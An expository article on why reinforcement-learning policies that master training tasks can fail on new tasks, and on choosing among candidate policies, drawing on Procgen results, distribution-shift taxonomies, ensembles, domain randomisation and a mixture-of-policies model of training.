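# Choosing reinforcement-learning policies when the test tasks differ from the training tasks

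## What does it mean to test a policy on tasks it was not trained on?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent toward actions that bring more reward. For much of the field's history, researchers tested agents in the same environments they had trained them in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this habit with the rest of machine learning, where training and test sets share no examples. They blame it for agents that do badly in slightly altered versions of their own environments. Anyone who wants to use an agent in a different environment needs to know how well it will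 do there, and usually also which of several trained agents to choose.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 simple video games. In one game, for example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. A program generates each maze from a number called the seed, which determines the walls, the colours and the position of the cheese. The agent sees the maze from above as a 64-by-64-pixel image. In the easy version of the benchmark, researchers train the agent on 200 mazes for 25 million steps and then test it, with no further learning, on mazes from the full range of seeds.

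### Tasks, policies and returns

Each maze is one task, and a task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything that happened before the current state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. In the maze, a state meets this requirement if it includes the walls and the positions of the mouse and cheese.

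A task is partially observable if the agent sees only part of the state. In the random mazes of *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for instance, the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it.

A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick actions from what it observes. Here it is a neural network that turns the image into a probability for each move. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to end, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted. J_M(π) is the expected return of π in task M, the average over many rollouts.

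A task distribution D gives a probability to every maze that the generator can produce. Average performance over the distribution is then

J_D(π) = E_{M∼D} [ J_M(π) ],

that is: draw a maze from D, take the policy's expected return in it, and average over draws. The training score is the same kind of average over only the 200 training mazes. Both numbers compress a good deal. A policy that always solves 80% of the mazes and never the rest has the same J_D as one that solves every maze four times out of five.

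Papers in this area often model the family of tasks as a single "contextual" MDP, in which a context (such as a seed or the strength of gravity) determines the task and stays fixed during a rollout. *Before We Adapt* (2026) still describes most work on the problem in these terms.

### Three test situations

The easiest test is to run the policy again on one of the 200 training mazes. Procgen's games follow deterministic rules, so two rollouts in the same maze differ only because the policy samples its moves from the probabilities it computes. More rollouts can confirm that a training score was not luck, but they don't show how well the policy does in other mazes.

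Whether a new rollout counts as a new task depends partly on how we define a task, as Irpan and Song (2019) point out in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. A simulated robot with a random starting position can be treated as one task with random starts or as a large family of tasks with one start each.

The Procgen protocol tests policies on new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. The same generator produces the training and test mazes, so there is no distribution shift. Training and test scores can still differ widely because the learning algorithm fits the policy to the training mazes, and 200 mazes are a small sample. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In the random mazes of 2018, the gap was still sizeable at 20,000.

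Even here, the training score may be of little help in choosing a policy. More recently, in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) trained two policies to imitate people playing 200 Procgen mazes. This is imitation learning, which copies demonstrations instead of maximising reward, but the test is the same. One policy copied players who saw the whole maze, and the other copied players who saw only the mouse's immediate surroundings and had to explore. The two policies scored about the same on the training mazes, but the one that copied the explorers did better on unseen mazes.

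A test on tasks from a different distribution is harder still. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese nearly always lay in the top-left corner, and tested it where the cheese lay elsewhere. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns almost the full return in training. Holding out more mazes from the training generator would not help much, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the average return on the training distribution. The standard practical case is a robot policy that engineers train in simulation and then run on a real machine.

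### What can shift

"A different distribution" is vague until someone specifies what differs. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction, with state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r, and split its probability into factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

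p(s) is the distribution of states at the start of a rollout. The other factors describe what the agent sees, how it acts, how the world responds and what reward the agent receives. Each can change by itself, and Wibowo and colleagues built an example of every case on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal.

| What shifts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Agent starts on the bottom side | Agent starts on the right side |
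| Observations | Local view centred on the agent | Same view, displaced by one cell along both axes |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
| Rewards | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the goal | −0.1, −1 and +1 |
| Policy implementation | Network outputs at full precision | Outputs rounded to a fixed step size |

The last row concerns the machinery that runs the policy, not the task. The taxonomy also separates what changes from when it changes. On this board, the change came during learning and the agents could adapt, but for a policy that is selected and then deployed, it comes between training and test. Some of the classifications are a matter of convention. For example, a layout that stays fixed during a rollout counts as part of the starting state, so a new maze is a new starting state.

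The kind of shift can reverse the ranking of candidate policies. Wibowo and colleagues regrouped results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark of visual changes, by the component that had shifted. On its simulated robot-hand tasks, two training methods called PIE-G and SGQN had similar success rates in training, roughly 86% and 89%. Under severe colour changes, PIE-G succeeded in 60% of attempts and SGQN in 32%. Under severe changes of camera view, PIE-G succeeded in 16% and SGQN in 51%. A developer who validated on recoloured scenes would therefore have chosen PIE-G, the worse method for deployment with a moved camera.

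A shift does not always show up in the agent's observations. Suppose an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and otherwise on the right. Later, the probability of starting on the left falls to 0.3, but someone has also mirrored the agent's camera. The first image of each rollout still shows "left" 70% of the time, even though both the starting probabilities and the camera have changed.

### The gap, overconfidence and selection regret

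The generalisation gap of a policy is its average return on training tasks minus its average return on test tasks:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π).

People often read a small gap as a mark of quality. It need not be one, as a mouse that moves at random shows: it does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero. Trained agents give less extreme examples. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, compared several methods on Procgen's mazes after training on 200 of them. Two of the results, averaged over ten training runs each, were these (a score of 10 would mean that the mouse always reached the cheese):

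| Policy trained with | Training mazes | Test mazes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAAC | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.3 | 1.3 |

IDAAC trains a policy to ignore irrelevant features of the image. ExpGen trains an ensemble of policies and explores whenever their next moves differ. IDAAC has a smaller gap between training and test scores than ExpGen, but it solves far fewer new mazes. In the same comparison, PPO, a standard training algorithm, scored 9.1 on the training mazes and 5.6 on new ones. Its test score was identical to IDAAC's, though its gap was more than four times as large. Cobbe and colleagues had already noted that in some Procgen games the gap is small only because both scores are poor.

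Kirk and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that benchmark tasks often look nothing like the eventual application. A user may then prefer an algorithm with a lower test score and a smaller gap, hoping that its performance in use will stay closer to its performance in training. That is reasonable where an unexpected drop in performance would do serious harm, but it assumes that a gap measured on one pair of task sets carries over to another. In the table above, it would also mean choosing IDAAC and solving 27 fewer mazes in every hundred. Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as a supplement to test performance, and add that its size means little when the test tasks are easier or harder than the training tasks, or use a different reward scale.

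Policy selection is the choice of one policy, call it π̂, from a set of candidates. The candidates may be checkpoints saved at different points of one training run, runs with different random seeds, different hyperparameter settings (the learning rate, for example) or different algorithms. Two things can go wrong. The selected policy may do worse than expected, and there may have been a better one in the set:

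Overconfidence = expected performance of π̂ − J_test(π̂), when this is positive.

Selection regret = max over candidates π of J_test(π) − J_test(π̂).

UCB-DrAC, a method that trains on altered copies of the images, scored 8.5 on the training mazes and 6.3 on the test mazes. A developer who chooses between it and PPO by training score picks PPO. If the developer also expects PPO to score 9.1 on the test mazes, where it scored 5.6, overconfidence is 3.5 and selection regret is 0.7. Adding ExpGen to the candidates reduces selection regret to zero, because it has the highest training and test scores of the three, but overconfidence is still 1.3. Regret depends on the order of the candidates and overconfidence on the level of the estimate, so a method can reduce one without changing the other. Some overconfidence arises even without a shift between training and test tasks, because the candidate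 with the best measured score has usually had some luck in the measurement.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "expected regret" to mean the shortfall from the best possible policy for a task. Selection regret is narrower, because if every candidate fails completely, selection regret is zero but expected regret is large.

### When one policy can be optimal everywhere

A policy can score poorly on test tasks even when nothing went wrong in learning. Irpan and Song propose that a benchmark for generalisation should satisfy the principle of unchanged optimality, which requires that some single policy be optimal for every training, validation and test task. Image classification meets this condition without deliberate effort, since a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone brightens it. Procgen's mazes, seen from above, also meet it, because the image shows the walls and the cheese, and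 a policy that works out the shortest route from the image is optimal in every maze.

Suppose now that the mouse can't see the cheese. Each maze is a single fork, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse gets one choice, with a reward of 1 if it chooses correctly. Each maze has a policy that earns a return of 1 on it, but no policy can average more than 1/2 over new mazes. If the 200 training mazes have distinctive wall colours, a network can learn which colour goes with which side and score 1 in training. The gap between its training and test scores is then 1/2, which looks like a bad case of memorisation, even though no policy could do better on average in the test mazes.

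The arithmetic behind this splits the average shortfall from each task's own optimum into two parts:

E_M[max_π′ J_M(π′)] − J_D(π) = { E_M[max_π′ J_M(π′)] − max_π′ J_D(π′) } + { max_π′ J_D(π′) − J_D(π) }.

The first bracket is the part of the shortfall caused by missing information, and the second is the part that better learning or better selection could still recover. Under unchanged optimality, the first bracket is zero, so the second accounts for the whole shortfall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues meet this condition in their main analysis by letting the policy observe which level it is in. At the hidden fork, the first bracket is 1/2 and the second is zero.

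Irpan and Song's own example is a simulated robot whose gravity or friction varies from task to task. The robot observes only the positions and velocities of its joints at one instant. It cannot work out the gravity from these, yet the right action depends on it. One can add the hidden quantity to the observation, or give the policy a memory so that it can infer the gravity from how its limbs have moved so far. Inferring it takes time, however, just as a mouse that may turn back at the fork always gets its cheese but arrives a few steps late half the time. Where the policy has no chance to gather such information, the aim has to change. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (2022) proves a lower bound showing that near-optimal performance in each individual test task cannot be guaranteed without further interaction there, so its goal is near-optimal performance on average.

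Unchanged optimality guarantees that a policy good for every task exists, but not that training will find it. Irpan and Song concede that a policy can maximise the training average and still fall short on the full distribution. Ghosh, Rahme, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent trained on a limited number of tasks remains uncertain about how a new task works even when it can see the whole state, so the task behaves like a partially observable one. On their account, a mouse that can see the entire maze but has trained on only 200 mazes is in a similar position to the mouse at the fork.

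## Why can a policy that masters its training tasks fail on new ones?

Policies that work in very different ways can reach the same maximum return on the training tasks. In Procgen's mazes, one policy might find the cheese by reading the walls, while another might recognise each of the 200 training mazes and replay a route that worked before. Both would score perfectly in training, but only the first has much chance of solving a new maze. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers worked out most of the reasons why training produces policies that fail on new tasks. Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely supported their explanations, but suggests the remedies are less simple than they seemed.

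### Memorising the training tasks

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much test scores can vary when training scores do not. Their agents moved through grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The best possible return in every maze was 2.1. They compared two kinds of network: a perceptron, which learns separate connections for every position in the maze, and a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere. In the simplest mazes, the three best agents of each kind averaged:

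| Training mazes | Training return (both networks) | Test return, perceptron | Test return, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The training return is the same in every row. A developer with only that number could not tell the best of these agents from the worst, and selection regret could be as high as 2.7.

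Zhang and colleagues tested how much the agents could memorise by randomly flipping the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes and keeping the result fixed for each maze. An object's appearance then did not predict its value, so an agent could score well only by remembering individual mazes. Agents trained on 1,000 of these mazes still averaged a return of 2.0 on them, but scored slightly below zero in ordinary test mazes. With 10,000 random mazes, the training return dropped to about 1.3, so there was a limit to how much the networks could memorise.

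However, a network that is better at memorising can also generalise better. A larger convolutional network fitted the random rewards better than the perceptron did (1.6 against 1.3 on 10,000 mazes), but it also did better in ordinary test mazes (1.4 against 0.9 after training on 100). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how well the network suits the task. An object in an ordinary maze is worth the same wherever it lies, and a convolutional network has that assumption built in.

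Adding noise to the training tasks can fail to expose memorisation. Researchers who used Atari games often tried this, either by starting the agent in a random position or through "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. Zhang and colleagues tried both on agents that did badly in new mazes, and the agents still scored highly on the training mazes, because an agent pushed slightly off course can still find its way.

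Later in 2018, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* showed how many training tasks it takes to overcome the problem in one game. In CoinRun, a character runs from left to right past obstacles towards a single coin. The experiment used two convolutional networks, an older one called Nature-CNN and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN, and gave every agent 256 million steps of training, however many levels it had. These are the percentages of levels solved, averaged over five runs:

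| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

As in Procgen, the training and test levels come from the same distribution. For both networks, the agent trained on 100 levels has the highest training score and the lowest test score. Choosing an agent by training score would lower the test score by 23 percentage points with Nature-CNN and 32 with IMPALA-CNN. The comparison is unfair because each agent's training score comes from its own set of levels, but it is the one available from a training log.

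The number of training levels needed to close the gap between training and test performance also differs a lot between environment families. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the gap had almost disappeared at 6,400 levels. In random mazes where the agent saw only its surroundings, it took about 64,000 levels to reach that point.

Noise during training did help in CoinRun, where replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, or rewarding it for keeping its choices varied, raised test scores more than standard methods such as dropout and data augmentation. This is compatible with the maze results because noise can make memorisation harder without preventing it. A high training score under noise therefore does not by itself show that a policy will do well on new tasks.

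More training on the same tasks may not improve a policy's performance on new ones. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with one that presses buttons at random, on the same levels. In Heist, a Procgen game where the agent must collect keys to reach a gem, agents trained for 25 million steps solved about 69% of their 200 training levels and 30% of unseen levels. Random play solved 35% and 32%. Agents trained for only 8 million steps solved 44% of the training levels and 29% of the unseen ones. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so the comparison does not isolate training time, but the gain on training levels clearly did not carry over to unseen ones.

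### Relying on features that do not carry over

A policy that replays a memorised route needs something in the observation to indicate its position. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. They trained agents on 47 levels and used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer, along with clouds and other background objects. Because the game is nearly deterministic, the time is a good indicator of how far the character has got and therefore what it should do next. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training score.

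Song and colleagues then blacked out the scoreboard during training. Average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. For the second network, the standard deviation between runs was 40. The gain is real but modest, perhaps because the clouds were still visible.

They describe the general situation by writing the observation in level θ as h(f(s), g_θ(s)). Here f(s) contains features that mean the same in every level, such as the character and the enemies, g_θ(s) contains features peculiar to the level, and h combines the two into one image. A linear example shows why training can't tell them apart. Suppose the best action in state s is Ps, for some matrix P. The agent sees the state in two encodings, W_c s and W_θ s. All levels share the matrix W_c, but each level has its own W_θ. Both matrices preserve all the information in s, in the sense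 that W_cᵀW_c = W_θᵀW_θ = I. Now take the policy

a = α · P W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α) · P W_θᵀ(W_θ s).

In the training level, this gives a = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps for every value of α, so all these policies are optimal. In a new level, W_θ is different, so the second term is wrong and only the policy with α = 1 still acts correctly. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start never removes the second term. In their simulations, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

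A network's architecture strongly affects which features it learns. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them designed for recognising photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen reached the maximum training score of 10, to the nearest half point, but their test scores ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. A network's size was a poor guide to how much it could memorise. In a control problem, Song and colleagues showed three networks only the level-specific part of the observation, so the networks could succeed only by memorising. The smallest memorised 30 levels, while the largest could not memorise two. In the mazes of Zhang and colleagues, however, the larger convolutional network memorised more.

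Recent work has found the same habit in agents that do not need to recognise a level. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that agents used the paddle's height to estimate where the ball was. This stops working when the opponent moves differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on, which people find no harder than the originals, and found that the agents often failed. Colour changes hardly affected agents that received a list of objects instead of an image, but most gameplay changes still made them fail. Cleaning up the observation therefore removes one source of misleading features, but an agent can still misuse accurate information, such as by relying on the paddle's position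 to locate the ball.

### Not knowing how a new task works

Some of the uncertainty about new tasks that Ghosh and colleagues describe would remain even with better features. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in each zoo it visits. It can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it reads every map in its training zoos correctly, so training favours the map. If it then misreads one in five new maps, peeking would have worked better. Each new map shows where the otters are, but the training maps are consistent with several ways of reading it, and the robot can't tell which is right.

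The general argument starts from D, everything the agent could learn from its training tasks. Many complete descriptions of the environment agree with D and disagree about tasks outside it. Call one such description M, an MDP that covers the whole family of tasks. Given prior probabilities for the different descriptions, Bayes' rule yields their probabilities after training, P(M | D). If the prior is right, the return to expect from a policy π at test time is

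E_{M∼P(M|D)} [ J_M(π) ].

This is also the return π would earn if M were drawn at the start of each rollout and kept fixed, and the agent could see the state but not M. This setup is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge rather than from a hidden part of the world.

A fully observed MDP always has an optimal policy that needs no memory and never chooses at random. In a POMDP, the best policy usually needs memory, because earlier events in the rollout are evidence about M. The best policy without memory may have to choose at random. An algorithm that treats the training tasks as an ordinary MDP can therefore master them and still learn the wrong kind of policy for new tasks.

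For example, in one guessing game, the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name its category, out of ten. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the rollout. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent guesses again about the same picture, for at most 20 steps. The policy that always names the right category is optimal for every picture, so the game satisfies Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality.

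Suppose that, after training, the evidence supports three answers for a new picture: "shirt" with probability 0.7, "T-shirt" with 0.2 and "coat" with 0.1. An agent without memory that always picks its favourite answer will say "shirt" every time, because the picture does not change after a mistake. It earns 0 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, which averages −6. An agent that works by elimination says "shirt", then "T-shirt", then "coat", and averages 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.4. Two other strategies fall in between:

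| Strategy | Expected return on the new picture |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely answer | −6.0 |
| Give the most likely answer once, then guess at random among all ten | −2.6 |
| Without memory, draw each guess with probability proportional to √p | −1.6 |
| Eliminate answers in order of likelihood | −0.4 |

If guesses are unlimited, the third strategy is the best possible without memory. It guesses unlikely answers with a higher probability than they have of being right, because never trying the right answer is penalized so heavily. On a training picture, where the agent is certain of the answer, all four strategies earn 0, so their training scores are the same. They differ greatly on new pictures, where an agent that keeps repeating its first guess would need that guess to be right 98% of the time to match the elimination agent.

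Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on the game using 10,000 images and DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. The agent did repeat its mistakes. On test images it did worse than both a variant that guessed at random after its first error and one that eliminated answers, although all three performed equally well in training.

Learning the best policy for each possible environment and then mixing those policies can fail. Suppose two descriptions of the environment are equally likely. Action A earns 1 under the first and −2 under the second, action B does the reverse, and waiting earns 0 under both. The best policy under each description never waits, but A, B and any mix of them average −0.5, so waiting is best. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can also fail. Ghosh and colleagues construct a branching maze in which the agent should choose at random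 at the first fork and follow a fixed rule after it. In a deep enough maze, a policy that is somewhat random at every fork does hardly better than one that is completely random.

These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how often they arise in practice. Some evidence comes from Procgen's mazes, where ExpGen, the method that explores when its policies disagree, solved far more new mazes than PPO. Keshari's results are weaker evidence. In Miner, another Procgen game, agents that sampled their moves from the trained policy's probabilities scored 5.93 on unseen levels. The same networks scored 0.60 when they always made the most probable move, which is worse than the 1.17 for random play. Keshari suggests that agents that always make the most probable move may repeat a failing sequence indefinitely, but did not isolate the cause. These agents also scored only about 1.2 on the training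 levels, against about 7.5 with sampling, so much of their low score comes from short training rather than uncertainty about new levels. In FruitBot, always making the most probable move worked better than sampling.

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond games to language models that search for a solution by trial and error. In one example with four equally likely answers, a policy that ignores feedback succeeds a quarter of the time, while an adaptive policy always succeeds.

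### Training an ensemble to represent the uncertainty

Nobody can write down P(M | D) for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble. Their method, LEEP, trains each of four policies on a random sample of the 200 training levels, drawn with replacement. Each policy misses some levels that the others have seen, and where the policies disagree, the training levels probably do not determine the best action.

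To act, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With two policies, suppose one goes left with probability 0.9 and the other goes right with probability 0.9. The maximum is 0.9 for both directions, so the combined policy picks each half of the time. If both go left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. It is decisive where its members agree and varies its choices where they don't. During training, each member i minimises

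L_RL(π_i) + α · E[ KL( π_i ‖ π_combined ) ],

where L_RL is the usual PPO loss and the second term is a penalty that grows as the member's action probabilities move away from those of the combined policy. Without the penalty, the members could each find a good but different solution that no single policy can imitate.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games where earlier work had found large gaps between training and test performance. On unseen levels, it beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network, which did not happen with LEEP. An ensemble trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, and averaging the members' probabilities worked less well than taking the maximum. Four games chosen for their large gaps are a narrow test, and four policies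 only crudely approximate a probability distribution. LEEP's policies also have no memory, so in the guessing game they could at best learn to vary their guesses, not to eliminate answers.

In the later paper *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) also support using ensembles but explain their benefit differently. They train one policy as usual, then train many fresh networks to copy it (distillation) and average the copies. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target from four shoulder positions in training and from any angle in the test. The training return was 1.17 regardless of the number of copies, while the test return was 0.78 with one copy, 0.86 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. Their theory assumes that the right behaviour is the same under rotation, and shows that an average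 over many networks follows this symmetry more closely than a single network does. This explanation does not involve the agent's uncertainty, so an ensemble's success on test tasks does not prove that uncertainty about the task caused the original failure.

### Do more varied training tasks solve the problem?

A common reply is that the agents had too few tasks to learn from. The CoinRun results support this, and so does the theory, since each new training task rules out some wrong descriptions of the environment and some misleading features. In the linear example above, a policy that relies on W_θ has to work on every training level at once, which gets harder as levels are added. Weltevrede and colleagues found the same effect on a small scale with the robot arm. With two, four and eight evenly spaced shoulder positions in training, test returns were 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11, while training returns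 barely changed.

In robotics, the usual way to vary training conditions is domain randomisation, which draws properties such as mass, friction or lighting at random for each training rollout. Without it, a policy may not transfer at all. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained without randomisation survived about as well in simulation as those trained with it, but vibrated strongly and fell over immediately on the physical robot. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated quadcopter to balance a pendulum, with and without random changes of up to 10% in mass, inertia and motor response. The policy trained with fixed physics earned more reward than the other during training (428 against 398), but less on 1,000 test rollouts with randomised physics (440 against 643).

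That test drew on the same kind of variation as the training. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the usual condition for success is that the randomised range includes the true properties of the target. A wider range is more likely to include them, but it can also make the policy perform worse, because a policy that cannot tell how heavy its robot is has to act in a way that is tolerable for every weight in the range. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with ranges tuned for the robot.

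In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of three algorithms on 18 control tasks, with five widths of randomisation. The two widest settings included all the shifted test conditions, but widening the range did not steadily improve test performance. Its effect depended on the task, the algorithm and the test. Including the test conditions in training lets a policy learn about them, but the policy still has to find one way of acting that suits them all.

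Adding variety to the training tasks breaks only the associations that it varies. More levels from one generator help with new levels from that generator, and randomised friction helps with changes in friction. In a million more games of Pong against the same opponent, the opponent's paddle would still move with the ball, so the agent would have no reason to stop watching the paddle. Breaking an association some of the time can be enough, but whoever designs the training has to know which one to break. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents that choose tools by superficial cues in the prompt, and found that the habit largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%.

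Changes in the rules themselves are harder to cover. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks within one environment does not in general prepare an agent for environments that work differently, and that training has to include different sets of rules. Some evidence suggests that this can help. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a language model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four kinds of coding environment did better on mathematics, which it had not trained on, than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. How far such gains extend depends on how much the new environments have in common with the old ones, which the number of training tasks does not measure.

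## Can training itself select the policy that fails elsewhere?

A language model can behave in many ways before reinforcement learning begins, because it has learned to imitate text by many writers. Reinforcement learning may then mostly change how often the model uses each behavior. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of language models trained to reason, found that selecting among strategies learned in earlier training sometimes contributes more to the gains than improving those strategies. If several strategies do equally well on the training tasks, training can select one that fails elsewhere.

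### Training as a change of weights

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe this process with a simple model. Given a prompt x, the probability of a response y is

π_w(y | x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y | x).

Each π_i is a complete policy, which may act differently on different kinds of task, and w_i is the probability of using it. Training leaves the policies as they are and changes only the weights. These depend on adjustable numbers η_i, called logits, through the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1:

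w_i = e^{η_i} / Σ_j e^{η_j}.

Let r_i be the expected reward of policy i on the training tasks. (Each rollout here is a single response, so reward and return are the same.) The whole mixture then earns R̄ = Σ_i w_i r_i on average. Raising η_i increases w_i at the rate w_i(1 − w_i) and lowers every other weight w_j at the rate w_i w_j. Gradient ascent on R̄ therefore moves the logit by

dη_i/dt = w_i(1 − w_i) r_i − Σ_{j≠i} w_i w_j r_j = w_i (r_i − R̄).

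During training, a policy's logit rises if its reward is above the current average and falls if its reward is below it. The logit changes faster the more weight the policy already has. The change does not depend on the policy's performance on test tasks.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if training continues, any policy that earns less than the best training reward eventually loses all its weight. They also prove that among policies that tie for the best reward, one that starts with more weight than another keeps increasing its lead.

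The second result follows from a change of variable. Let v_i = e^{−η_i} and Z = Σ_j e^{η_j}, so that w_i = 1/(v_i Z). Then

dv_i/dt = −(r_i − R̄)/Z.

The right-hand side is the same for two tied policies, so their v's shrink by equal amounts and the difference between them stays fixed. The ratio of their weights, w_i/w_j = v_j/v_i = 1 + (v_j − v_i)/v_i, therefore grows as v_i shrinks.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how the tied policies eventually share the weight. The one that starts with the most weight ends up with all of it, unless another starts with exactly the same weight. The changes in the logits always add up to zero, because Σ_i w_i(r_i − R̄) = R̄ − R̄ = 0, so the product of all the v's is constant. The v of every inferior policy grows without limit, so the product of the tied policies' v's must shrink to zero. Since the differences between the tied policies' v's are fixed,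 only the smallest can shrink to zero, and it belongs to the policy with the most weight.

### A narrow policy that wins

Suppose a model contains three policies:

| Policy | Starting weight | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At the start, R̄ = 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.82. The general policy's logit rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036 and the narrow policy's at 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, while the weak policy's falls at 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.126. Following the equations from there gives:

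| Stage of training | General | Narrow | Weak | Mean training reward | Mean test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Early | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Middle | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Late | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The training reward rises throughout training while the test reward falls. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its training reward will pick the last one, which is the worst on the test tasks. Validation on fresh tasks from the training distribution would not help, because the narrow policy earns a reward of 1 on those too.

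If the general policy had started at 0.5 and the narrow one at 0.2, training would have ended with the general policy instead. The training reward would again be 1, and the test reward would also be 1. This is underspecification, where several solutions fit the training distribution equally well but behave differently outside it. A developer who has the final policies from both runs can't tell them apart by their scores on training tasks, and choosing the wrong one gives a selection regret of 1.

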